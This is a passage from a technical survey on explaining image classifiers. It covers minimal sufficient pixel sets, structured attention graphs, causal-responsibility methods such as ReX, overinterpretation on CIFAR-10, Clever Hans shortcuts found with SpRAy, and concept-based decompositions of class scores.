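MoXI is similar to beam search with a beam of one, except that it tries every remaining patch at each step. Beam search saves time by using the heatmap to limit which patches it tries. A set of ten patches can include only patches from the top 24, which excludes about half the grid. Like MoXI, beam search can also miss patches that raise the confidence only in combination. A beam of three took 11 seconds per picture and a beam of 15 took 28, compared with 3 seconds for Grad-CAM.

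In the main experiments, the hidden patches were black, with softened edges so that the network would not treat sharp corners as features. When the patches were blurred instead, smaller sets were enough. Shitole and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the false edges that black patches add. A blurred region can remain recognisable, so *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the same group at Oregon State University, recommends checking that the network's confidence on the fully blurred picture is close to zero.

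### Reading the sets as a rule

A list of sufficient sets can be read as a logical rule, with "and" between the patches in a set and "or" between the sets. If a picture has the sufficient sets {A, B} and {C, D}, the rule is "(A and B) or (C and D)". For the any-two-of-three bicycle, the rule is "(front and rear) or (front and frame) or (rear and frame)".

The rule contains no "not" because Shitole and colleagues assume that the classifier is monotonic, meaning that uncovering more of the picture never lowers its confidence. The ladybug picture, which was classified as an "eft" when a few more pixels appeared, shows that real classifiers can violate this assumption. The rule would predict "ladybug" for every masked picture that includes the sufficient set, so it is safer to treat the rule as a summary of the sets that the search tested.

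The rule can also be very long when written as a list of minimal sufficient sets. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening prove in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) that n parts can have as many of these sets as there are ways to choose half of the parts. The any-two-of-three bicycle reaches this limit with three sets. A classifier that looks for green in at least 24 of 49 patches would reach it on an all-green picture, with about 63 trillion sets, even though its rule can be stated in one short sentence.

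### How large the sets are, and how many

Shitole and colleagues ran the search on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, using VGG, a convolutional network from 2014. For 80% of the photographs, they found a sufficient set of at most 10 of the 49 patches, about a fifth of the picture. When Grad-CAM chose the patches, ten were enough for only about 50%. As with MoXI, the comparison favours the search because it checks the classifier's confidence while choosing patches. Still, the results show that VGG can usually decide from a small part of the picture, and that Grad-CAM often fails to find such a part.

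The number of alternative sets is less clear. On average, the widest beam search found 1.87 sets per photograph if no two sets could share a patch, and 4.51 if they could share one. Shitole and colleagues round these figures to two and five. But in a second table in the same paper, 79% of photographs have only one non-overlapping set, 15% have two, and 3% have three or four, an average of about 1.2. The figures for sets that may share a patch also conflict, since 59% of photographs in the second table have a single set. The retrospective agrees with the second table, reporting more than one explanation for about 30% of images when sets may share a patch. The safer conclusion is that most of these decisions had one known sufficient set and a sizeable minority had several.

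All these counts are lower limits, because a wider beam finds more sets. They also vary with the network, averaging 1.73 sets for ResNet-50 and 3.41 for VGG.

### Structured attention graphs

Beam search often returns many near-copies of the same set. Shitole and colleagues summarise the results in a diagram called a structured attention graph. They first choose three sets, keeping the overlap between them as small as possible. They add one set at a time, always taking the candidate whose largest overlap with any set already chosen is smallest. These three sets form the top row of the graph, each shown as a small copy of the picture with only its patches visible, next to the classifier's confidence.

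Below each set, the graph shows every version with one patch removed, each as a small picture with the classifier's confidence and a red outline around the missing patch. These smaller sets branch in the same way, and a branch ends once the confidence falls below 40%. Without this limit the graph would be unreadable, since a set of ten patches has ten versions with one patch missing and 45 with two missing.

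The top row shows the alternative sets, and the drop in confidence from one row to the next shows how much each patch matters when the others in its set are present. The larger the drop, the less the remaining patches can make up for the missing one. The graph distinguishes all three bicycle classifiers. OR has two sets in the top row, while AND and the adding classifier have one each. Removing a patch from that set lowers the confidence to 0 for AND and to 0.5 for the adding classifier.

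One of the published graphs shows that VGG misclassified a photograph of a seashore as "shopping cart" because a fence on the coast looked like one. The confidence was above 83% with the fence and its reflection visible, and 52% with the fence alone. The reflection alone was not enough for the class, so it was supporting evidence that depended on the fence. In a user study, people predicted the classifier's behaviour better with these graphs than with heatmaps, but took longer to read them.

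### Searching by responsibility

A fixed grid can cut through the part that matters, and a sufficient patch may contain many unnecessary pixels. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, avoid the grid with a search based on the theory of actual causality, which analyses what caused a particular event. They treat a pixel as a cause of the decision if masking it changes the class, possibly after some other pixels have already disappeared without changing it. Its responsibility is

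1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other pixels that must disappear first. For the AND bicycle, masking either wheel changes the class at once, so k is 0 and each wheel has a responsibility of 1. For OR, one wheel has to disappear before the other matters, so each has 1/2.

The search first cuts the picture into four random rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination of them. It computes the responsibility of each rectangle, cuts each one with a responsibility above zero into four again, and continues until the pieces are small or all four are equally responsible. Because a single series of cuts gives a crude map, the 2021 version averages the results of 50 random starts. It then adds pixels to a blank picture in order of responsibility until the classifier outputs the original class again. The algorithm is called "compositional" because it builds its answer from parts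 of parts.

Chockler, Kroening and Sun designed the method for partly hidden objects. In one test, they covered parts of ImageNet photographs with patches unrelated to the object. More than 60% of their explanations included no part of the patches, nearly 20 percentage points more than with RISE, the next best method.

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2026), Chockler, Kelly and colleagues developed the search into a tool called ReX. They redefined a pixel's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives the example that a part that is enough alone gets 1, and a part that needs four others gets 1/5. Each wheel of the AND bicycle now gets 1/2 and each wheel of the OR bicycle gets 1, which reverses their order under the old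 definition. The new definition measures how close a part is to being enough alone, rather than how easily removing it changes the predicted class. The published pseudocode still contains the old formula, although a worked example beside it follows the new definition.

ReX's explanations cover 3% to 5% of the picture on average. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre was enough for the classifier to answer "bus". Another sufficient set, on the other side of the person, consisted of the front tyre and a sliver of the rear one, which suggests that the front tyre was not quite enough on its own.

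ReX does not guarantee that its sets are minimal. If a classifier is monotonic, checking a set of ten parts takes ten more runs, each with one part removed. If the classifier isn't monotonic, a much smaller subset might restore the class even though every set of nine fails, so a full check has to cover all 1,023 smaller sets, including the empty one. A full check is infeasible for sets of hundreds of pixels. Kelly and Chockler state that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time in every case.

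### Two meanings of "enough"

Shitole and colleagues require a set to keep 90% of the original confidence, whereas ReX requires it to keep the class in first place. Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose the classifier gives a picture a confidence of 0.3 for "fox" and less for every other class. A set that yields 0.27 for "fox" and 0.4 for "hyena" meets the 90% condition, but "hyena" is now in first place. Conversely, the washbasin explanation kept its class in first place with a confidence of only 0.04.

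Chockler, Kelly and Kroening object that any combination of patches would count as sufficient if the threshold were low enough. This is true, but the problem is limited at the usual threshold of 90%. When they ran the beam search on ResNet-50 at that threshold, 94% of the sets it found kept the original class in first place on ImageNet photographs, and 84% did on Pascal VOC photographs. At a threshold close to zero, only 1% or 2% did.

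Their own tool, MultEX, looks for several sufficient sets on ReX's responsibility map. It uncovers the pixels under a randomly placed circle and enlarges the circle if the class does not return. If that fails too, it moves the circle towards areas of higher responsibility. Once the circle contains enough pixels to restore the class, MultEX removes the unnecessary ones. Finally, it selects sets that do not overlap. Under both conditions, MultEX found more than one set for 48% of about 3,900 ImageNet photographs, compared with 30% for beam search under the 90% condition alone. When MultEX only had to keep the class in first place, the share rose to 92%. The number of sufficient sets found therefore depends heavily on how much confidence the classifier has to retain.

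Looking for alternative sets can expose errors that a single explanation would miss. In a photograph of a tennis player, two of the sets that were enough for "racket" contained part of the racket. A third contained part of the player's shorts, and the classifier's confidence was slightly higher for this set, at 0.25 compared with about 0.23.

### What newer networks need

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) used ReX to compare 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average share of the picture that a sufficient set covers, with three networks of each kind.

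| Kind of network | Share of the picture |
|---|---|
| EVA, very large vision transformers | 5–7% |
| ConvNeXt-V2, modern convolutional networks | 5–8% |
| ViT, standard vision transformers | 10–16% |
| ResNet-152 | 13–14% |
| Inception, older convolutional networks | 23–25% |

The sets also lay in different places. The average overlap between sets from the best networks of each kind was between 0.14 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets. Knowing which set is enough for one classifier is therefore little help in predicting what another would need. Wrong answers required sets 2.6% larger than right answers did, after allowing for differences between the networks.

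Kelly and colleagues suggest that the smallest sets may be a sign of overfitting, where the network relies on details specific to its training pictures. They also suggest that some networks may be better than others at handling pictures with 95% of their pixels blanked out, which are unlike ordinary photographs. The size of the sets does not show which explanation is right. Many sets are so small that a person might not recognise the object in them.

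### Building confidence jointly or choosing among alternatives

Sufficient sets from many images can show how a network combines evidence. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used beam search to find these sets for 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with blurred patches as the baseline. They removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept a given share of the original confidence. They call these smaller sets subexplanations.

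They call a network compositional if its confidence declines gradually as patches are removed from a sufficient set, and disjunctive if many different small sets are each sufficient. The adding bicycle is compositional and the OR bicycle is disjunctive. The table shows averages per photograph for eight of the networks. Distilled transformers learned partly by imitating the outputs of a convolutional network.

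| Network | Kind | Sufficient sets | Patches per set | Subexplanations keeping 80% | Subexplanations keeping 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 27 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | same design, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 89 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | modern convolutional | 10.3 | 6.1 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | undistilled transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 222 | 7,268 |
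| DeiT-S | undistilled transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S distilled | distilled transformer | 10.2 | 5.8 | 58 | 468 |
| LeViT-256 | distilled transformer | 12.6 | 5.5 | 55 | 254 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt and the undistilled transformers build their confidence jointly from many patches, while traditional convolutional networks and distilled transformers rely on alternative small sets. The last column supports the claim about joint use, with thousands of subexplanations for the first group and hundreds for the second. The claim about alternative small sets fits the distilled transformers and the newer version of ResNet50, but it fits the two older networks less well because they have fewer sufficient sets than Swin-T or DeiT-S, and their sets are only slightly smaller.

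The contrast is also weaker when a smaller set has to keep 80% of the confidence. DeiT-S then has 72 subexplanations, fewer than the newer ResNet50. The undistilled transformers stand out mostly because they retain a middling confidence after losing several patches.

ConvNeXt has both many small sufficient sets and many subexplanations. This may explain why Chockler, Kelly and Kroening grouped it with ResNet-50 rather than with a vision transformer. They compared the number of sufficient sets, and ConvNeXt resembles the newer convolutional networks on that measure.

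To find out what makes a network compositional, Jiang and colleagues changed ConvNeXt-T one step at a time. With smaller filters, which each cover less of the picture, the number of subexplanations that keep half the confidence fell from 5,360 to 3,090. It fell to 673 when they also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales all the channels of a picture together, with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately. Comparable changes to Swin-T reduced the number from 7,268 to 4,276 and then to 943. The type of normalisation therefore mattered more than whether the network used convolution or attention.

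They propose that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate the decision, so losing the patch behind one of them does a lot of damage. The strongest channels were indeed more dominant in the networks with batch normalisation. But normalisation cannot be the only factor, since distillation cut the count for DeiT-S from 2,408 to 468 without changing the type of normalisation.

### How much of this is set size?

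Larger sufficient sets have more subsets that could count as subexplanations, since six patches have 64 subsets and eight have 256. The undistilled transformers have the largest sets, so part of their lead could be due simply to the size of those sets.

The averages in the table also seem inconsistent. Swin-T averages 7,268 subexplanations, but nine sets of eight patches have only 2,286 smaller non-empty subsets in total. ConvNeXt-T averages 5,360, but its ten sets of six patches have only 620. Unless the count includes the same subset more than once, most of the total must come from a minority of photographs with very large sufficient sets, since a single set of 16 patches has more than 65,000 subsets. Jiang and colleagues' published distributions do show that the undistilled transformers need unusually large sets for a considerable number of photographs.

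The normalisation experiment is the best check. With small filters, ConvNeXt-T had 9.31 sufficient sets per photograph with either normalisation, and the sets averaged 6.56 patches with layer normalisation and 6.50 with batch normalisation. The number of subexplanations still differed by a factor of 4.6. Average set size therefore can't explain the effect of normalisation, although a difference in the few largest sets still could. Reporting the fraction of subsets that keep half the confidence for each set size would show whether it does.

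The choice of baseline also has a large effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced blurring with plain grey, Swin-T's count fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt-T's from 5,360 to 769, while ResNet50's fell only from 297 to 234. This cut Swin-T's count from 24 times ResNet50's to 6 times. Swin-T's sufficient sets also became smaller than ResNet50's, at 7.0 patches compared with 7.7. The claim that transformers keep more confidence as patches disappear holds with either baseline, but the claim that they need larger sets holds only with blurring.

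### Enough is not the same as necessary

MoXI's two search directions could select different patches because a part can be sufficient without being necessary, like each wheel of the OR bicycle, or necessary without being sufficient, like each wheel of the AND bicycle. In a photograph of a school bus, the Oregon State group came across a small patch that was enough for a confident answer, yet removing it hardly lowered the confidence. This first led them to look for multiple explanations.

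If a picture's sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C, D}, removing the class means breaking both, by removing A or B as well as C or D. The smallest necessary sets are then {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}. Kelly and Chockler prove more generally that in a monotonic classifier, every sufficient set shares at least one part with every necessary set. If they shared none, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set intact. A complete list of sufficient sets would therefore also give the necessary ones. But a search provides only a partial list, so a part can look indispensable because the search missed a sufficient set without it.

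Kelly and Chockler also look for sets that are both sufficient and necessary, which they call complete. Their algorithm takes pixels in ReX's order of responsibility, adding them to a blank picture and removing them from the original. It stops when the classifier assigns the class to the first picture and no longer assigns it to the second. For the OR bicycle, the complete set contains both wheels. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses sufficient and complete sets to alter medical images so that a classifier's answer changes.

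After the complete set was removed from each image, the classifier labelled the ladybug a "leaf beetle" and the washbasin a "toilet seat". It labelled a colobus monkey a guenon, another kind of monkey, when the pixels around the muzzle were removed. The classifier therefore needed those pixels to identify the animal as a colobus, but the rest of the picture was enough to identify it as a monkey.

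A complete set may not reproduce the original confidence. The washbasin's complete set raised it from 0.6 to 0.76, so some of the remaining pixels must have counted against the class. Small sets explain the classifier's choice of class much better than its confidence. Keeping the same class took about 4% of a picture on average, while restoring the exact confidence took about 53%, and 82% for the washbasin.

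Sufficiency also holds only for the background tested. A stricter definition, from work on logic-based explanations, requires the classifier to give the same class whatever the other pixels contain. Practical methods for finding such sets usually require a monotonic or linear classifier, which rules out ordinary image networks. Kelly and Chockler propose testing a set against several backgrounds, for instance by laying it over other pictures. *MiSS* (2026), which finds minimal sufficient sets for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, assumes monotonicity, and its guarantee holds only for the chosen input, division into parts, masking method and threshold. The same limits apply to photographs, where wheels that are enough for "bicycle" on a black background may not be enough on a busy street.

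## What if the decisive parts look meaningless to a person?

The sufficient sets described so far consisted of patches or connected regions, so most of them showed a recognisable piece of the picture. If a search can keep any individual pixels, it often leaves a scatter of dots in which people recognise nothing. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, use "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. They argue that the dots are genuine patterns in standard photograph collections, which classifiers learn because they help predict the labels. The dots could also be a by-product of the search and the masking.

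### Fifty-one pixels

Carter and colleagues find the dots by backward selection. The search starts from the whole picture. At each step, it masks each remaining pixel in turn and permanently removes the one whose loss lowers the confidence least. When no pixels are left, it restores them in reverse order until the confidence reaches a threshold such as 0.99. The restored pixels are a sufficient input subset, the pixel-level counterpart of a minimal sufficient explanation. Backward selection works well for parts that matter only in combination, unlike a greedy search that starts from an empty picture. For the AND bicycle, it removes the background first and keeps both wheels.

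They applied the search to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. On average, between 2.2% and 2.5% of the pixels were enough for a confidence of 0.99. For the main experiment, they kept the last 5% of pixels to survive the search, or 51 per picture. They then trained new networks from scratch on 51-pixel versions of the training pictures and tested them on 51-pixel versions of the test pictures.

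| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on whole pictures | Its accuracy on the chosen pixels | Accuracy of new networks trained on the chosen pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 94.9–95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.1–92.6% |

The original networks were almost as accurate on the dots as on whole pictures, and slightly more confident, by 0.01 to 0.04 on average. Some extra confidence is to be expected, because the search discards pixels that count against the predicted class. On 51 random pixels, the original networks were 10% accurate, the same as guessing. New networks trained on random pixels reached 50% to 54%.

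Four people classified 100 of the pictures, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They got 19% right when 5% of the pixels were visible, 40% when 30% were visible and 68% when half were visible. People get about 94% of whole CIFAR-10 pictures right.

ImageNet pictures are too large for the full search, which would take about four billion runs of the classifier per picture. Carter and colleagues therefore used the gradient to rank the pixels and removed 100 at a time. Inception v3, an older convolutional network, classified 74% of pictures correctly from 10% of their pixels, compared with 77% from whole pictures. A new network trained on such pixels reached 71%. ResNet-50's accuracy fell much further, from 76% to 45%.

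Many of the chosen pixels lay outside the object. For "pizza" they traced the plate and the table, for "giant panda" they included bamboo, and for "traffic light" they lay in the sky. They also clustered along the image borders, which Carter and colleagues interpret as heavy reliance on backgrounds. But the gradient shortcut tended to select border pixels on CIFAR-10 too, where the full search had produced a different pattern, so the location of the pixels depends partly on the algorithm.

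### Real evidence or a by-product?

The pixels chosen for one network are of little use to another. One ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy on the pixels chosen for it. On the same pixels, a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, scored 25.8%, VGG16 27.5% and ResNet20 29.2%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the photographs contain many different patterns and that each network learns its own selection. People's score of 19% is far below the first network's, but not far below those of the other networks, which also had no part in choosing the pixels.

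It is harder to explain why new networks can learn to classify dots that existing networks cannot. One possibility is that the choice of pixels gives away the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right. If a mask covers the object, a new network can learn the class from the position of the mask. They split the information that a masked picture x′ carries about the class C into three terms, where M is the mask:

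I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term is the information the visible pixels add once the mask is known. The second is the information the mask carries by itself, and the third is what the mask still adds once the masked picture is known. If hidden pixels have a special value such as zero, anyone can read the mask from the picture, so the third term is zero and the leak in the second term counts in full. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) similarly defines a leak as a case where knowing which method selected the pixels changes the probability of the label beyond what the pixel values imply.

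Carter and colleagues' own results suggest that the selected dots leak ResNet18's prediction. ResNet20 reaches 92.5% accuracy when trained on whole pictures and 94.9% when trained on the dots selected using ResNet18, which matches ResNet18's accuracy. On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures, the same change raises ResNet20's accuracy from 69% to 75%, again matching ResNet18. A network is unlikely to learn more from 5% of the pixels than from all of them unless the selection helps. The selection could help by removing distracting background, but what it removed depended on ResNet18's prediction. Carter and colleagues based the search on the predicted class so that the dots would not reveal the true label, but they can still reveal the prediction, which is nearly always right.

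They also stress that the dots are unmodified pixels, unlike adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier. However, blanking out the other pixels changes the contrasts between neighbours. A lone brown pixel surrounded by blank ones has an edge on every side that is not in the photograph, and convolutional filters respond to such contrasts. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, identify artificial edges as the main way a mask can produce a class that the original picture did not support.

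The result is only partly an artefact, though. On ImageNet, an Inception network trained on a random 10% of each image's pixels reached 64.5% accuracy, not far below the 71.4% for chosen pixels. The correct class was among its top five answers 85% of the time with random pixels and 84% with chosen ones. Ten percent of an Inception input is about 9,000 pixels, as many as in a complete 95-by-95 picture, so a good deal of the object survives even if people struggle to see it.

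Both explanations seem to be partly right. Scattered pixels do contain information that a network can learn to use and people can't easily read, but much of the near-perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10 probably comes from how the pixels were selected. The experiments also don't show that a classifier relies on the 51 chosen pixels when it has all 1,024. There are about 10^87 ways to choose 51 pixels, so the search could find a combination that just happens to work. One useful test would be to replace the chosen pixels in the whole photograph with estimates from their neighbours and see whether the confidence falls. Another would be to run the same search for a wrong class. If that search usually succeeds, finding a sufficient set for the right class is weak evidence about what the classifier used.

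Carter and colleagues found that averaging several networks, or blanking out a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, makes the sufficient sets larger. They take this as a sign of less overinterpretation. For blanking, another explanation could be that a network used to missing pixels reacts less to masking, as it should. Blanking lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised it from 75% to 80% on corrupted pictures, and that gain is useful under either explanation.

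### What newer networks add

Kelly and colleagues compared 15 networks and found that newer ones still have small sufficient sets. But they also report that the sets ReX finds nearly always lie inside or overlap the object as people outline it. ReX narrows down rectangles instead of removing single pixels, so it is more likely to find connected pieces.

*EXP-CAM* (2025) shows that even a tiny set of pixels can be meaningful to a person. About 2% of the pixels in an otter photograph were enough to preserve the label with high confidence, and they showed mainly the face and the texture of the fur. The same method traced a wrong answer, "paint brush" for a wooden toilet seat, to the decorative print on the seat.

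The evidence that overinterpretation causes mistakes has become weaker. Carter and colleagues found smaller sufficient sets for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones, and suggested that relying on a few odd pixels leads to errors. Kelly and colleagues found slightly larger sets for misclassified pictures. The disagreement may come from their definitions of "sufficient". Carter and colleagues required the pixels to reach a fixed confidence, while Kelly and colleagues required them to keep the same top class. Neither study shows whether recent networks rely on meaningless dots. Carter and colleagues tried only one vision transformer and published a few examples, which look as scattered as the others, and Kelly and colleagues did not test whether people could recognise their sets.

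### Shortcuts that people can recognise

Classifiers can also rely on irrelevant parts that are easy to see. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a case in PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner. An older type of classifier, not a deep network, had learned to recognise horses largely by this tag, and heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the tag.

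They confirmed this by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" answer, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". For a deep network trained on the same collection, the highlighted regions were the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag hardly changed the output. Such edits give much stronger evidence than a sufficient set alone, because they leave the rest of the photograph in place.

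One heatmap can reveal a tag only if someone happens to look at a picture that has one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps of a whole collection into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class and shrink it.
2. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is, for example with exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), where h_i and h_j are the two maps and σ sets how quickly similarity fades.
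3. Treat the heatmaps as points in a network of similarities and use its structure to find clusters.
4. Inspect the pictures in each cluster to work out what they have in common.

For "horse", the clusters corresponded to a horse and rider, a tag in upright pictures, a tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the deep network that the group had missed when inspecting heatmaps by eye. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding added to make the pictures square, which usually continued the plain blue of the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's predictions.

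In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They trained networks on small datasets in which a shortcut nearly always matched the label in at least one class. In one version, a watermark was usually bold on smiling faces and faint on others. The classifier was right on 94% of validation pictures with the same pattern, but on only 51% of test pictures where the watermark was unrelated to the smile.

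SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions of their data. It worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. When the shortcut was the watermark, only 20% of the pictures it assigned to one rare group belonged there. When the classifier had to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, SpRAy often sorted the pictures by background colour instead. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have done the same. The rare groups had about ten pictures in a thousand, so SpRAy may do better on larger collections.

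They also compared five ways of correcting the classifiers. The most successful was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped to develop. It alters each picture until the classifier's answer changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If only the watermark has become bolder, the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. It produced the highest accuracy, averaged over the groups, in six of the nine versions, and raised it from 51% to 80% in the watermark example. A separate network trained on balanced data served as the teacher in these tests. In practice the teacher would be a person, who would have to recognise what changed, so the method suits watermarks better than scattered dots.

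### Readable or faithful

Carter and colleagues conclude that if a classifier relies on dots, a faithful explanation has to show dots, and a method that favours tidy, object-shaped regions will reassure people when they should be worried. But a method without that bias can produce dots even when the classifier relies on the object, because it can exploit how the classifier responds to strange pictures.

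Methods that optimise a mask have to choose between these risks. They give every pixel a visibility m between 0 and 1 and look for the mask that maximises

average of p_c(m × picture + (1 − m) × replacement) − λ × sum of m

where p_c is the confidence in the class, the replacement is for example blur or noise, and λ controls how strongly the method favours small masks. Without further constraints, the result is full of artefacts, so the usual practice is to force the mask to be smooth. Kolek and colleagues object that a smooth mask can't separate a fine pattern from whatever lies next to it. If a classifier uses the thin bars of a cage, the mask will show the bird between them as well.

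Their alternative, ShearletX, describes the picture as edges and textures of different sizes, positions and directions, then applies the mask to that description. The result resembles a sketch that keeps only the lines, textures and colours the classifier needs. They prove that this masking cannot create new edges in an idealised picture with unlimited resolution, and their experiments indicate that the same holds for digital pictures. ShearletX can therefore show finer detail than a smooth mask with less risk of inventing it. For the same reason, it could not display isolated dots, even if the classifier used them.

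A mask that closely follows an object's outline can also mislead the classifier. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a sunglasses-shaped mask can reveal the sunglasses it covers. If the classifier still predicts "sunglasses", a researcher may wrongly attribute the prediction to the visible parts of the face.

Some uses of a heatmap don't require a person to read it. Delzer and Bender found that readable heatmaps of faces did not necessarily form useful clusters, while maps of lower visual quality often worked very well for the pictures with plain backgrounds. Clustering depended on the maps being consistent within a group and different between groups. A person can then compare the photographs in each cluster instead of interpreting the maps, but this helps only if the photographs share something recognisable.

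## Can the parts be named as well as located?

A heatmap that marks the lower half of a street photograph doesn't show whether the classifier responded to a wheel, the asphalt or a shadow. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on vision models, Fel (2024) argues that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what the classifier recognises there. One remedy is to look inside the network for concepts, which are directions or patterns in its activity that correspond to things people can recognise, such as fur or a wheel. Another is to divide the picture into parts that already have a description.

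### A class as a sum of concepts

In many networks the last step is simple. The last convolutional layer produces a vector of activity for each cell of a coarse grid, and the network averages these into a single vector a. The raw score of a class is then w · a plus a constant, where w is a learned list of weights, the class direction. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) rewrites this direction as a weighted sum of concept directions q and a remainder r:

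w = u₁q₁ + u₂q₂ + … + u_n q_n + r

The concept directions come from Broden, a collection of pictures with labelled outlines of objects and their parts. For each of 660 concepts, Zhou and colleagues trained a small linear detector that recognises the concept from the activity in one cell. They then built the sum one concept at a time, always adding the concept that most reduced the remainder. They required all the weights u to be positive, because "not a sofa" is harder to interpret than "sofa".

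Multiplying both sides by a splits the class score in the same way, so the contribution of concept i is u_i (q_i · a). Since a is an average over the grid, computing the same product for each cell gives every concept its own heatmap.

Suppose the activity has only three numbers and the class direction for "bicycle" is (3, 2, 1). If "wheel" is the direction (1, 0, 0) and "frame" is (0, 1, 0), then "bicycle" is 3 × wheel + 2 × frame, with a remainder of (0, 0, 1). For a picture with average activity (2, 1, 2), the score is 6 + 2 + 2 = 10, so the wheel contributes 60%, the frame 20% and the remainder 20%. Suppose also that the grid has four cells, and the first number is 4 in the two cells that contain wheels and 0 in the others. The wheel heatmap is then 12, 12, 0 and 0, which averages to the wheel's contribution of 6.

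These shares depend on which other concepts are in the dictionary. Suppose we add "motorbike", with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). It is closer to the class direction than any other concept, so the method picks it first, then adds a little "wheel" and no "frame". The explanation of the same score becomes 73% motorbike, 7% wheel and 20% remainder, although the classifier has not changed.

In one published example, a network recognised a topiary garden with contributions of 21% from "hedge", 8% from "palm", 7% from "tail" and 6% from "brush". The remainder was 46%, lower than the mean of 65.9% for ResNet50 on scene photographs. Most of what determined ResNet50's decisions on those photographs therefore had no name. A larger dictionary might reduce the remainder, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it might not approach zero, because the network may use visual features that match no human concept.

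The names can also be wrong. VGG16 correctly recognised a pedestrian crossing, and the decomposition listed "airplane" among the main contributors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons. The "airplane" detector may instead have partly learned to recognise something that often surrounds aircraft, such as painted tarmac. One would have to look at what else activates that direction to tell these explanations apart.

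### Learning the concepts from the network

Dictionary learning avoids a fixed list of names by extracting the concepts from the network's own activity. If each row of a table H holds the activity for one patch, the aim is to find two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

H ≈ Z × D

Each row of D is a concept direction, and Z lists how much of each concept each patch contains. Suppose three patches have activities (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3). Two concepts, A = (1, 2) and B = (3, 1), reproduce them exactly, because the third patch is A + B. Placing each patch's amount of A at the patch's position in the image gives A's heatmap, which marks the first and third patches.

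CRAFT, a method from 2023, uses a factorisation of this kind in which no amount is negative. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT can split it further by repeating the factorisation in an earlier layer. CRAFT then varies the amount of each concept and measures how the classifier's output changes. If the class score in the example is the sum of all the activities, it is 14 with both concepts and 8 without A, so A accounts for 6.

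Fel shows that earlier concept methods also consist of an extraction step and an importance step, and that the importance step implicitly applies attribution to concepts instead of pixels. It therefore has the same problems as pixel attribution. For example, if two concepts can replace each other, removing only one leaves the output unchanged, so both look unimportant.

The extracted concepts have no names, so a person has to name each one by looking at the patches with the largest amounts of it, or at synthetic pictures optimised to activate it.

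### Sparse autoencoders and broken concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary with more concepts than the activity vector has numbers, but uses only a few of them for any one input. Its first half turns an activity vector x into a list of amounts z, and its second half rebuilds x from them:

z = σ(W₁(x − b)), x̂ = W₂z + b

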